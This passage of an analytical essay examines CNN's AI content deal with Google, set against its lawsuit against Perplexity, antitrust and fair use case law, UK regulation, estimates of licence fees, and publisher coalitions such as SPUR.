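A lawsuit against Google would probably also be harder for CNN to win than one against Perplexity. CNN welcomed Google's crawler for years, and Google says it obeys robots.txt. CNN has not publicly accused Google of disguising its crawlers or of giving away whole subscriber articles. Google could argue that CNN was always able to block its crawler, although CNN would have lost readers by doing so.

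### Does CNN treat everyone alike?

CNN presents the lawsuit and the deal as following one rule, that AI companies must pay for its content or be sued. When it sued Perplexity, it said that it preferred "sensible licensing arrangements" and that companies that refused would pay damages instead. Stelter reports that its statement ended with "There is no free option." CNN also mentioned deals and talks with "responsible industry players", a phrase it used again when it announced the Google deal in October. It had stated the rule five months earlier, so it evidently did not invent it to justify that deal.

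CNN's dealings with Perplexity support this account. CNN tried to reach a paid deal with Perplexity before suing, and it waited more than five months after its demand letter to file the suit. If it had simply wanted to make an example of a weak opponent, it would have had little reason to negotiate first.

The rule has exceptions, or at least long delays. Google had been running AI Overviews for more than two years before any payment to CNN for AI uses became public. CNN has sued no AI company except Perplexity, though it almost certainly doesn't have contracts with all the others. CNN may be waiting to act in some of these cases. It alleges that Perplexity had used its work since 2022, but it didn't send Perplexity a demand letter for more than three years.

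The alternative explanation is that CNN could do without Perplexity but not without Google. The best evidence is in CNN's complaint, where CNN says it lets search engines use its content to send readers to its site, not to "keep users within their own search ecosystem". CNN wrote this to distinguish Perplexity from ordinary search, but the quoted phrase also describes what publishers say Google's AI Overviews do. CNN did not publicly apply the principle to Google, and less than five months later it announced a partnership with the company.

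CNN could block Perplexity's crawler and lose almost nothing, but for most of this period it could not leave Google's AI answers without giving up search visitors. It was therefore less free to refuse Google than to refuse Perplexity. CNN could still have sued Google, as other publishers that need Google's traffic have done.

CNN changed owners between suing Perplexity and announcing the Google deal, but that explains little about why it treated the two companies differently. The Google talks probably began before Skydance took over, and Skydance has apparently kept the lawsuit going.

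CNN's combination of lawsuits and licences is common among publishers. Stelter calls it a "two-track approach" and lists Gannett, *Time*, *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel* among the publishers that have signed with Perplexity. A lawsuit can also end in a commercial deal. Tobitt reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) that *Folha de S. Paulo*, one of the first members of Google's pilot, settled its case against OpenAI with such a deal in June. CNN has left open the possibility of a similar settlement with Perplexity.

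Suing Perplexity could also strengthen CNN's position with Google. If the court ruled that an AI company needs a licence to index news and use it to answer questions, Google would have more reason to pay when its contract with CNN came up for renewal. If Perplexity won on fair use, Google could make the same argument and offer less. CNN hasn't said that it planned this, but its lawyers almost certainly noticed the possibility.

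CNN seems to want payment from every AI company, and its talks with Perplexity are good evidence of that. But its dependence on Google better explains why it never publicly refused or challenged Google's unpaid use. The size of Google's fee would help test this, since a large payment would suggest that Google met CNN's price, and a token one that CNN accepted what Google offered. Perplexity may ask the court to make CNN hand over the contract, because the fee is relevant to what a licence was worth.

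## Could CNN have refused Google, and would the law have made Google pay?

By October 2026 CNN could keep its stories out of Google's AI answers and still appear in ordinary search results, which it could not have done a year earlier. But refusing would have earned it nothing, and Google could still have answered readers' questions from other outlets' stories. No American court appears to have ordered Google to pay a publisher for AI answers. Two weeks before CNN announced its deal, a federal judge dismissed the best-known antitrust suit on the subject.

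### The cost of refusing

Before Google introduced a separate switch for AI answers, a site could stay out of AI Overviews only by giving up its search snippets or, as Computer Weekly reports, by leaving traditional search results. Neither choice was realistic for CNN, which still gets tens of millions of search visits a month.

The switch removed most of this difficulty, because a site that opts out stays in ordinary results and in the Discover feed, 9to5Google reports. The main remaining risk is losing a place in the Top Stories rows inside AI Overviews. Kyle Sutton, who heads search at *The Washington Post*, said publishers seem to be seeing those rows "a lot more often", according to Search Engine Journal. If so, sites that opt out are giving up more visibility than before.

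A bigger problem for CNN is that it can withdraw only its own stories. If enough publishers opted out that Google stopped showing overviews for news, they could share up to 25 more clicks per 100 affected searches, based on Agarwal and Sen's experiment. If CNN opted out alone, Google would write the overview from other outlets' reports. CNN would gain almost none of those clicks and lose the few that came through its own links in the overview. Each publisher therefore has a reason to stay in, even if all would do better by leaving together.

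CNN could not safely have organised a joint withdrawal with other publishers, because US antitrust law can treat an agreement among competitors to boycott a customer as illegal, even when the customer is much larger than they are. The proposed Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have let publishers bargain jointly with companies such as Google, but it stalled in Congress in 2022.

Exclusive stories are the exception. If CNN alone has the county engineer's account of the Harlan River bridge, Google's answer is worse without CNN, at least until another outlet repeats the account. CNN's bargaining power comes mostly from such exclusives.

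### Penske's antitrust suit

Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, sued Google in September 2025 in the federal court in Washington. The education company Chegg had brought a similar suit. As SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the complaint, Penske alleged that Google sends search traffic to publishers only on condition that they supply three other things:

- snippets for its results pages
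- articles for training its Gemini models
- material to retrieve for AI Overviews

Lawyers call this reciprocal dealing. Columbia Journalism Review, with help from the antitrust scholar John Mark Newman, explains it as requiring customers to give something in return for using a service. In the classic American example, Consolidated Foods, a large buyer of groceries, owned a maker of dehydrated onion and garlic and pressed its suppliers to buy from that subsidiary. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1965, because suppliers that feared losing a big customer might buy its onions even when a rival's were better or cheaper.

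Penske needed to show that Google had the power to coerce it, and an earlier ruling helped. Amit Mehta, the judge in its case, had ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. At a hearing on Penske's suit, Mehta pressed Google on whether that monopoly enabled it to take publishers' content for AI answers, according to Search Engine Journal. PYMNTS's *Google Asks Judge to Reject Media Company Claims Over AI Search Overviews* (2026) reports that in January Google had asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it has no duty to index publishers' pages on the terms they prefer. US law generally supports that position, because even a monopolist may usually choose whom it deals with and how.

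Mehta dismissed both suits on 30 September 2026. He wrote that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). The main problem was that reciprocal dealing requires an agreement. Penske described an exchange in which publishers give Google content in return for visitors, but Mehta found that the companies had shown only an "expectation" of traffic if they made their content available for free, which he called "simply how a general search engine works" (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Over Google's AI Search Summaries Dismissed*).

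The same reasoning applies to a restaurant and a restaurant guide. The restaurant lets the guide's inspector in because it hopes for diners, but the guide has promised none. If the next edition prints the restaurant's recipes and readers start cooking at home, the restaurant loses business, but it still cannot say that the guide sold it diners in exchange for recipes.

The reasoning is convincing about traffic, since Google never committed to sending Penske any visitors, but less convincing about a place in the index. For most of the period in dispute, a publisher that wanted an ordinary listing in Search also had to let Google use its pages in AI answers, which looks like a condition even without a signed contract.

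Mehta had already described the arrangement in similar terms. In March 2026 he dismissed a suit by local newspaper publishers who had accused Google of tying, which means making customers buy one product to get another. Press Gazette quotes him as saying that their allegation was really "a sale of one product conditioned on the reciprocal supply of another". He also held that Search and AI Overviews were not separate products, as a tying claim requires. Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* reports that he sided with Google "across the board". Penske's theory fit his description much better than tying did, but it also failed.

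Mehta said he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers whose work Google repurposes without paying. But he thought that dealing with the economic harm innovation may cause was a job for lawmakers, and that antitrust law could not do it for them. Under Canada's Online News Act, Google agreed in 2023 to pay Canadian news organisations C$100 million a year. Congress has not passed a similar law for American publishers.

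The losing side can appeal, normally within 30 days of the judgment, but no appeal appears to have become public by early December. Mehta had ruled on complaints that the companies had already amended, so amending them again seems unlikely to help. Other courts may disagree with him. Wilts (2026) reports in *Chegg, Penske lean on Yelp case* that a similar tying claim by the review site Yelp survived in California.

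The monopoly ruling is also under appeal. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the US government and Google asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026. Publishers would lose the finding that suits like Penske's rely on if Google won, and even if the government won, a publisher in Mehta's court would still have to prove an agreement.

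CNN had probably settled most of its contract before the September ruling. But both sides had known about the March decision for months, and it can only have weakened the threat of an antitrust suit against Google.

### Does copyright law require Google to pay?

Mehta did not rule on copyright, which gives publishers a separate legal route. Copying CNN's articles without permission is infringement unless Google has a defence, and its main defence would be fair use. Judges decide fair use by weighing four factors together. The table roughly assesses each factor for Google's two main AI uses.

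| Fair use factor | Training a model on CNN's stories | Retrieving a CNN story to write an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial | Commercial, but the model learns to do many things that a news story does not do. Leans towards Google | Commercial, and the answer may do the same job as the story. Closer, and leans towards CNN if the answer is long |
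| Nature of the work | News is published and largely factual. Leans slightly towards Google | The same |
| Amount used | Whole articles, though courts sometimes accept this when the purpose requires it | A short fact favours Google; long stretches of CNN's wording favour CNN |
| Effect on the market for the work, or on its value | Disputed. Depends on competing output and on whether lost licence fees count | Favours CNN where copied wording replaces a visit, but not where facts alone do |

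Two appeal decisions from New York show that courts could rule either way on retrieval. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the court allowed Google to scan millions of whole books for a search tool that showed readers only snippets. The judges imagined a student who needs the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds it in a snippet, and no longer needs the book. The author loses a sale, but that loss does not count against Google because copyright does not protect the date. The same argument would cover a reader who learns from an AI Overview that the detour on Route 9 adds 25 minutes and never opens CNN's story.

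In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the same appeals court ruled for a television network. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 channels and let its clients search the transcripts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court found some value in helping people locate footage, but not enough to excuse making almost all of Fox's content available without payment. Google's position is therefore much stronger when it directs readers to CNN or reports a fact than when it delivers much of CNN's content.

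Most AI answers fall between a snippet and a ten-minute clip. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon in New York let news publishers pursue a claim that summaries by the AI company Cohere infringed their copyright even when the wording was not identical. She did not decide whether the summaries infringed, but the ruling still helps publishers because AI Overviews usually paraphrase.

Courts have said more about training, mostly in cases about books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The authors had not alleged that Anthropic's model gave users copies of their books, so the ruling does little to protect a company whose AI answers reproduce news stories.

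Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same California court also ruled for the AI company, but he thought that training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with those it was trained on. Meta won because the authors suing it had produced almost no evidence of this.

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, by contrast, the courts sided with the publisher. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, copied summaries of legal points from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, to train a competing search tool. Thomson Reuters won in the trial court in February 2025, and the Third Circuit appeals court upheld the ruling in 2026, as Abu-Fadel notes. The appeals court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*,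 though copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in pending AI suits almost immediately. Ross resembles an AI search company in that it used a publisher's work to build a competing product. But the decision binds only federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, and CNN would be more likely to sue in New York or California.

Publishers continue to sue AI companies. On 24 June 2026, a coalition that publishes nearly 400 local and regional newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft, according to PYMNTS. The *New York Times* sued the same two companies in December 2023, and publishers are still waiting for a fair use ruling in that case.

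Google also has a defence that OpenAI lacks. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a Nevada writer sued over the copies of his web pages that Google stored and showed to users. The court ruled for Google partly because he knew that a simple instruction on his pages would have prevented this and chose not to use it, which the court treated as permission. Google could argue that CNN gave the same permission by letting its crawler in for years.

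The new switch strengthens this defence. Before June 2026, a publisher could argue that it had not freely consented to AI Overviews, because it could refuse them only by damaging its search listing. A publisher that now leaves the switch on "include" has a harder time making that argument, because refusing is less damaging and doing nothing therefore looks more like consent.

Authors and artists are suing Google in California over AI training. In September 2025 Judge Eumi Lee let part of their case proceed but dismissed the claims about ten models because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) describes a later hearing on whether thousands of creators can sue as a group when Google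 already holds licences for so much of the content on its services. A large publisher suing alone would avoid having to group claims, but it would have to check what its own earlier agreements with Google allowed.

### Do lost licence fees count as harm?

If lost licence fees count as market harm, CNN could point to the fee Google did not pay. Google could reply that this argument is circular, because it assumes Google had to pay. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for AI training. Chhabria found the argument circular, while Alsup held that copyright law does not entitle authors to control that market.

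Courts in New York partly avoid this circularity. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), scientists at an oil company photocopied journal articles for their files. The appeals court agreed that counting every imaginable fee would be circular, so it counted only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers had already set up an agency that sold photocopying licences, so the lost income was real. The appeals court reasoned similarly in *TVEyes*, and the trial judge in *Ross* counted a potential market for AI training data.

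This makes contracts between publishers and AI companies useful evidence. A publisher claiming lost AI fees in 2020 would have had few sales to point to, but by October 2026 it could point to CNN and the hundreds of other publications in Google's pilot. The *Texaco* approach has a weakness, because its reasoning can become circular over time. A cautious company may buy a licence it doesn't need, just to avoid a lawsuit. If enough companies do this, their payments create a market, and courts may then treat unpaid use as harmful because that market exists.

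The evidence is also weaker when the licensed use differs from the one in dispute. A contract for article overviews in Google News shows little about a market for training, or for AI Overviews, which Google still builds largely from pages it does not pay for. Google's separate test of payments for content that contributes significantly to its AI answers, which Abu-Fadel mentions, would be better evidence of a market for AI Overviews. A careful lawyer for Google would also have stated in each contract that paying does not admit a legal duty to pay.

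Together, the rulings give CNN a reasonable claim over answers that closely follow its wording, a weaker one over training, and almost none over facts. That was enough to worry Google's lawyers, but CNN could not have counted on winning money in court.

### Regulators in Britain and the European Union

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, did more than any American court to make refusal possible. British law lets it set rules for a company it designates as having "strategic market status", and it designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025. It proposed rules for Google's treatment of publishers in January 2026 and imposed them on 3 June. The *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to let publishers keep content collected for Search out of AI answers and out of the training and fine-tuning of its models. Google may not rank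 a site lower in ordinary results for using these controls. It must also credit sources clearly and give publishers detailed figures on how readers engage with their content in AI answers.

Google has nine months to comply, according to V2 Radio's *Google Search given nine months to implement UK conduct requirement*, so the deadline is in early March 2027. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) still listed the same duties when the regulator updated it in August.

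In February 2026 Sulina Connal, Google's head of news partnerships in Europe, called separate controls a "huge engineering project" because AI is "integral to how search works", Tobitt reports. Yet Google began testing a switch less than four months later. The CMA concluded that the burden was unlikely to be high because Google had already announced in March that it was developing such controls, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*. Connal may have meant a switch for each page, which is harder to build than one for a whole site. Google told the CMA that page-level control was feasible but would take the full nine months.

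The rules do not make Google pay anyone. The CMA expects the opt-out to put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals", because they can withhold their content. How much stronger depends on how specific the controls are. Many publishers asked for separate controls over training, fine-tuning and retrieval so that they could set a price for each. Several also wanted to leave AI Mode without leaving AI Overviews, which they might feel obliged to stay in because of its prominence. The CMA did not see a convincing case for more detailed controls than those it imposed, but said it would, if necessary, work on further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value".

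The European Commission opened its own antitrust investigation in December 2025. According to PYMNTS, it is examining whether Google used publishers' content for AI features on its results page without paying them properly or letting them refuse. PYMNTS mentioned no decision when it described the case in late June 2026. Such investigations have no legal deadline and often last for years. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to change its conduct. France's competition authority fined Google €250 million in March 2024, partly for using publishers' content in its chatbot, then called Bard, without telling them.

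CNN has already benefited indirectly from the British rules, because Google chose to offer the switch in the United States too. The CMA defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, which does not exclude an American network, but its powers concern services linked to the United Kingdom, so it could not have forced Google to offer the switch for searches made in Atlanta. Google may have done so because one system is easier to run than two, or because it hoped to satisfy other regulators before they acted. It could presumably withdraw the switch in the United States without breaking British law. A ruling in Brussels could also help CNN indirectly, but not in time for a contract announced in October 2026.

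### CNN's alternatives in October 2026

CNN had several choices besides the contract it signed, none of them obviously better.

| Alternative | Possible gain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in AI answers without a contract | Links from those answers, and freedom to leave later | No fee, and silence may look like permission |
| Use the switch and sign nothing | A clear refusal on record, and rights left to sell | No links from AI answers, which Google would write from rivals' stories |
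| Sue for copyright infringement | Damages, and perhaps a precedent | Years of expense against CNN's main source of search visits, with an uncertain result |
| Sue under antitrust law | Damages or a change in Google's conduct | Mehta had just rejected the same kind of claim |
| Wait for a major fair use ruling, then negotiate | A higher price if publishers win | No income while waiting, and a lower price if they lose |

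An antitrust suit was the least attractive option. A copyright suit against Google was more promising, but CNN was already paying for one against Perplexity, where it has stronger facts and less to lose. It could wait to see how courts rule in that case and in the *Times* case against OpenAI instead of starting another.

CNN's strongest alternative to signing was to wait for a court ruling. Suppose, with invented figures, that Google offered CNN $10 million a year for three years. CNN could instead wait a year for the ruling and then sell the remaining two years, at $20 million a year if publishers won or $5 million a year if they lost. Signing at once would bring in $30 million, while waiting would bring in $40 million after a win or $10 million after a loss. CNN could therefore expect to earn more by waiting only if it thought publishers had more than a two-in-three chance of winning. The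 decisions so far hardly justify that much confidence, and the ruling could easily take longer than a year.

CNN could have got some of the benefit of waiting by signing a short contract, taking the fee and negotiating again once the courts had ruled. A long contract would fix the price before anyone knew what the law required. If CNN also promised to stay in Google's AI features, it can't threaten to leave them until the contract ends, and it should have charged extra for that promise.

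## What might the deal be worth, and are such deals fair to publishers?

CNN and Google have not disclosed the fee. Payments in similar deals suggest between $4 million and $18 million a year, which would be at most 1% of CNN's revenue. A publisher deciding alone is almost certainly better off accepting money on that scale than refusing it. Whether the price is fair is harder to judge, because it partly reflects how little any single publisher can hurt Google by refusing.

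### What other publishers reportedly receive

The closest evidence comes from Google's contracts in Britain. Ponsford (2026), in *The prisoner's dilemma*, reports that these AI deals run for two years and that *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* earn "single figure millions" a year from them. He does not name his sources, and the phrase covers anything from one million to nine million, presumably in pounds. Google's spokesperson responded to his question about the sums but gave no figures.

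The table compares the best-known deals, including CNN's. The companies have confirmed that the deals exist, but every sum comes from press reports, and no buyer or seller appears to have confirmed any figure.

| Payer | Publisher | Date | Length | Yearly payment | Rights covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News Corp | May 2024 | 5 years | Reported: over $50 million on average | Stories from a dozen major titles and many regional ones |
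| Meta | News Corp | March 2026 | At least 3 years | Reported: up to $50 million | Retrieval of new US and UK stories; training on other content, such as archives |
| Amazon | *The New York Times* | May 2025 | Multi-year | Reported: $20 million to $25 million | Summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa; training |
| OpenAI | Axel Springer | December 2023 | 3 years | Reported: about $13 million | Stories from *Politico*, *Bild* and other titles |
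| OpenAI | *Financial Times* | April 2024 | Multi-year | Reported: $5 million to $10 million | Archive and current reporting |
| Google | Reddit | February 2024 | Not public | Reported: about $60 million | Users' posts, for training and search |
| Google | *The Guardian*, *Financial Times* | By August 2026 | Reported: 2 years | Reported: single-figure millions | Not public |
| Meta | CNN and others | December 2025 | Multi-year | Not public | Current news in the Meta AI assistant, with links |
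| Google | CNN | October 2026 | Multi-year | Not public | "Enhanced content rights" |

The figures for the three largest news deals all come from *The Wall Street Journal*. Engadget's *The New York Times and Amazon's AI licensing deal* repeats the *Journal*'s figure for Amazon, and Roush (2026), in *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal*, repeats its figure for Meta. A *Journal* article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima puts the OpenAI deal at potentially more than $250 million over five years. The *Journal*'s reporters may have had good access because News Corp owns the paper, but News Corp also benefits if other AI companies come to see $50 million a year as the going rate. Spokespeople for News Corp and Meta confirmed a multi-year deal but would not discuss its terms, according to TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*.

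The figures for Axel Springer, Reddit and the *Financial Times*' OpenAI deal come from Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list that the public relations website compiled from other outlets' reports. Only about one in five deals on the list has a dollar figure, and those are probably the larger ones, since larger deals are more likely to make news. Press Gazette notes that OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year in 2024, and that the British publisher Future considered its OpenAI deal "not financially material".

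CNN's only other publicly known AI customer is Meta, which announced its deals with CNN, Fox News, *Le Monde* and others on 5 December 2025. CNN and Perplexity had abandoned their term sheet eleven days earlier, so CNN was probably negotiating with both companies at once. When it sued Perplexity, CNN claimed to have several "active agreements" with AI companies, according to its own report of the suit, carried by KEYT. Everything-PR lists only Meta and Google as CNN's customers, but CNN may have signed other deals without announcing them.

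### Why these prices don't transfer to CNN

Scaling other publishers' deals to CNN in two simple ways gives very different results. Amazon's payments come to nearly 1% of *The New York Times*' 2024 revenue, Engadget reports. The same share of the $1.8 billion that CNN's former owner projected for 2026 would be almost $18 million. News Corp's deal with OpenAI covers twelve well-known titles, and an equal split of $50 million among them gives about $4 million each.

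The first method probably gives too high a price, because CNN earns most of its revenue from television, while the features Google has shown use text. The second probably gives too low a price, because CNN has a much larger audience than many of the twelve titles.

The rights also differ. Amazon may train its models on the *Times*' articles, while nobody outside Google and CNN knows whether Google may train on CNN's. Google also started from a different position than Amazon, because it was already collecting CNN's pages for Search and using them in AI Overviews without paying. Its contract therefore only had to cover what it could not already do. Digiday's *The Rundown* reports that Google told British lawmakers it would pay for access to journalism but not for training, and did not accept that it should pay for using journalism in AI Overviews.

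Ponsford nevertheless reports that the deals offered to British publishers include access for training. Both accounts can be true if Google bases its fee on the value of access and gets the training rights as part of the package. Jason Kint, who heads the publishers' trade group Digital Content Next, told Ponsford that Google bundles rights this way to avoid putting a price on content licensing itself.

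Google may also be paying CNN partly not to sue. Ponsford understands that the British contracts include a promise by the publisher not to sue. One of his sources said Google's deals have no "product value" and are "renting peace". If CNN made a similar promise, part of its fee depended on how much Google feared a lawsuit, which has little to do with what Amazon paid for recipes and sports coverage.

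### How many visits is $10 million worth?

Any fee is easier to judge against the advertising income that CNN gets from visits to its website. Assume that:

- Google pays CNN $10 million a year
- CNN earns $20 in advertising from every thousand visits
- those visits bring in no other income

The fee then equals the income from 500 million visits:

$10,000,000 ÷ $20 × 1,000 = 500,000,000

CNN received 48.4 million unpaid search visits in July 2026. At that rate, 500 million visits would take a little more than ten months. The next table shows how the answer changes with the fee and the advertising rate. The $9 and $31 columns use the rounded low and high ends of Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's estimate for a typical publisher, assuming each visitor reads one page.

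| Yearly fee | At $9 per thousand visits | At $20 | At $31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 556 million visits | 250 million | 161 million |
| $10 million | 1,111 million | 500 million | 323 million |
| $20 million | 2,222 million | 1,000 million | 645 million |

If visitors read two pages each and advertising income doubled, all these numbers would halve.

The answer depends most on the third assumption. Suppose one visit in 10,000 leads to an annual subscription at $69.99. Each thousand visits then brings in another $7, and $10 million equals the revenue from about 370 million visits. If one visit in 1,000 led to a subscription, the fee would equal the revenue from only 111 million visits, or less than ten weeks of CNN's search traffic. CNN has not published its actual rate. Many subscribers would also renew, which makes their visits worth more.

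In deciding whether to sign, CNN had to consider only the visits it would lose because of the contract, since AI Overviews were going to reduce its traffic anyway. At $20 per thousand visits, a $10 million fee would make up for losing 86% of CNN's current search visits. Summaries and audio briefings in Google News are very unlikely to cause a loss that large. Even $1 million would cover a loss of about 9%. Signing is therefore almost certainly profitable over a single year. The serious objections concern the long-term effects on prices and publishers' independence.

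### The case for the deals

Jon Slade, chief executive of the *Financial Times*, argued for such deals in a speech announcing his newspaper's agreement with Google in February 2026. In the speech, quoted by Tobitt, he said the existing system "rewards facsimiles and clickbait journalism". He wanted money to go instead to organisations that "check and recheck stories before publication" and pay for investigations. He also thought AI companies would benefit, because their products need reliable reporting, which somebody has to fund.

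The invented bridge story shows the problem Slade described. CNN pays a reporter to find the county engineer, and another website rewrites the story in ten minutes. Both sites earn advertising money from each click, so the copy can be more profitable than the original. A licence could correct this by paying CNN for finding the engineer. But a flat fee rewards that work only indirectly, because CNN would receive the same amount even in a year when it published no exclusives.

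Slade praised Google for "showing up to the debate" and for recognising what mattered to his newspaper in a licence, though he did not say what that was. He had just signed the contract, so he was unlikely to criticise it.

Google emphasises publishers' influence over its products. At the same conference, Sulina Connal described a "two-way exchange" in which publishers' complaints led to new features. She said Google developed Preferred Sources after publishers worried about getting lost among other content, and added links to AI Overviews after they raised concerns about attribution. The Gemini app also began to highlight links to publications that a user subscribes to. Connal asked publishers to help Google define "signature journalism" in an AI world.

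These examples are good evidence that Google listens to publishers, but not that the paid members have more influence than others. Preferred Sources and the extra links are also open to publications outside the pilot.

Early knowledge may be worth more to a publication in the pilot. If Google shares the results, the publication can learn how readers react to AI summaries of its stories before the format spreads. It could use this to decide what to put behind its paywall or how much to charge when the contract comes up for renewal.

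Publishers also have practical reasons to sign. One told Ponsford that it had weighed the traffic it was losing to AI Overviews against the new income and planned to accept. Another said that Google was at least talking to publishers and trying to put its use of their work on a legal footing, while other AI companies simply took it. *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026) reports that in June Google accepted the need for a new arrangement.

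### The case against, and one prediction tested

Days after the pilot's launch, Buttle (2025) argued in *Google's AI deals repeat Showcase playbook* that Google was taking the same approach as with News Showcase, its older payment scheme. Buttle is a consultant who once worked for the *Financial Times* and later co-founded a coalition of publishers. He thought regulators would eventually force Google to let publishers control how AI uses their work, and that Google had two ways to prepare.

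The deal could create a market in which publishers set prices and earn money each time their work appears in AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini. Or it could pay for minor products that few people use, under contracts that also let Google use the content in Search and AI. Buttle expected the second outcome, predicting that Google would sign the largest publishers first to establish the normal terms, then add others only as it needed their content. Buttle thought smaller publishers were "likely to be left in the cold". PPC Land raised a similar objection to what it called a "two-tier system".

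The prediction about small publishers looks wrong so far. By October 2026 the pilot's 400 publications included the *Texas Tribune*, Oil City News and Shaw Media's local newspapers. Buttle was closer on the order, because the nine members Google named at the launch were mostly large national titles. He had also allowed for later expansion if Google needed more content, which makes his broader theory hard to disprove, since almost any growth would fit it.

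Membership also doesn't indicate how much a publisher is paid. Nobody appears to have reported what Google pays a small local member, and the amount could be trivial. Most of the publishers Google already pays for news are still outside the pilot. Google told Ponsford in August that 2,800 publications took part in News Showcase, seven times as many as had joined the AI pilot by October.

Google has since moved some way towards the market Buttle wanted, with a separate test of payments for contributions to AI answers. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that this "AI contribution pilot" has attracted small and mid-sized publishers more than large ones, and that members can leave at any time.

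But Google decides which contributions count and how much they are worth. A member sees one monthly figure in its Search Console account, with no explanation of how Google calculated it. One person described the scheme to Davies and Guaglione as "quite black box", and critics suspect its main purpose is legal protection.

Buttle's objection to flat fees has held up better than his forecast about membership. Suppose Google pays CNN a flat $10 million a year and uses its stories in 500 million AI answers in the first year, or two cents per answer. If the number of answers quadruples by the third year, Google pays half a cent for each and keeps all the extra value. Payment per use would protect CNN against this, but CNN's income would fall if Google's systems began to use other sources more, and CNN could not easily check how often its stories were used.

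A mixed contract, with a guaranteed sum and an extra payment for heavy use, would share the risk. Several publishers told Digiday they favoured this model for deals with Google. They also wanted meaningful revenue, clearer terms and more control. These are sensible tests of fairness, but outsiders can't apply them to CNN's contract because it is secret.

Publishers also may not be choosing freely. Ponsford understands that Google presents its contracts as take-it-or-leave-it offers. Kint pointed out that publishers that lost their Showcase money might have to lay off journalists, while suing Google could cost hundreds of millions. CNN could survive without a fee worth 1% of its revenue, so this pressure was probably weaker for CNN than for a local newspaper.

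### SPUR and Really Simple Licensing

Publishers are also working together to improve their position. On 12 October 2026, three days before CNN announced its deal, *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and the French news agency AFP joined a coalition called Standards for Publisher Usage Rights, or SPUR. The BBC, the *Financial Times*, *The Guardian*, Sky News and *The Telegraph* launched it in February. Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, counts more than 40 new members in October, including an associate member, Press Gazette, which published both Buttle's and Ponsford's articles. InternetUA's *CNN і Google уклали угоду щодо ШІ в журналістиці* (2026) puts the total at more than 80 members in over 20 countries. None of these reports lists CNN as a member.

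Owen (2026), in *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*, mentions SPUR's nickname, the "NATO of news". The nickname overstates the members' commitment, since they do not promise to defend one another as NATO's members do. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, explains that SPUR does not negotiate licences for its members, who remain free to sign their own. SPUR is developing shared technical standards and a licensing framework. EANA's *European Alliance of News Agencies Joins the SPUR Coalition as Affiliate Member* (2026) describes SPUR's aim as enabling publishers to "control and monitor" how AI applications use their content.

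Common standards could still improve a publisher's contract. For example, if the industry agreed on what counts as one "use" of an article, a publisher could ask every AI company for the same usage report and compare what each pays. Rebecca Grossman-Cohen, an executive at *The New York Times*, said the *Times* wanted standards that are "not unilaterally set by tech platforms".

Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, is more flexible than robots.txt. Its first part is a file listing the terms on which crawlers may use a website's content. CNN could use it to let search engines index the bridge story for free, charge for its use in AI answers and forbid its use in training. But the file alone can't make an AI company pay.

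The second part, the RSL Collective, is modelled on the organisations that collect royalties for musicians. It plans to sell AI companies one licence for all its members' content at a single price, which would spare both sides thousands of separate negotiations. About 1,500 media organisations, including *The Guardian*, AP and Reddit, had joined when the Reuters Institute described it, but the licence was not yet active.

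Danish publishers have gone furthest in bargaining as a group, which has prevented cheap deals but not yet produced good ones. One organisation, DPCMO, represents almost the entire Danish news industry. It has interim agreements with Google and other search engines over the snippets they show, but still disagrees with Google about the final price. When the Reuters Institute looked at the scheme, no Danish news organisation had signed separately with OpenAI, so OpenAI could not use a deal with one publisher to put pressure on the others. The publishers had also received no licence fees from OpenAI, and DPCMO is now suing it.

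### Do separate deals weaken the collective effort?

One of Ponsford's sources calls Google's offers a prisoner's dilemma. In the classic version, the police hold two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whether or not the other talks, so both talk and serve longer than if both had stayed silent. The source sees "no upside to saying no", because competitors have "already caved".

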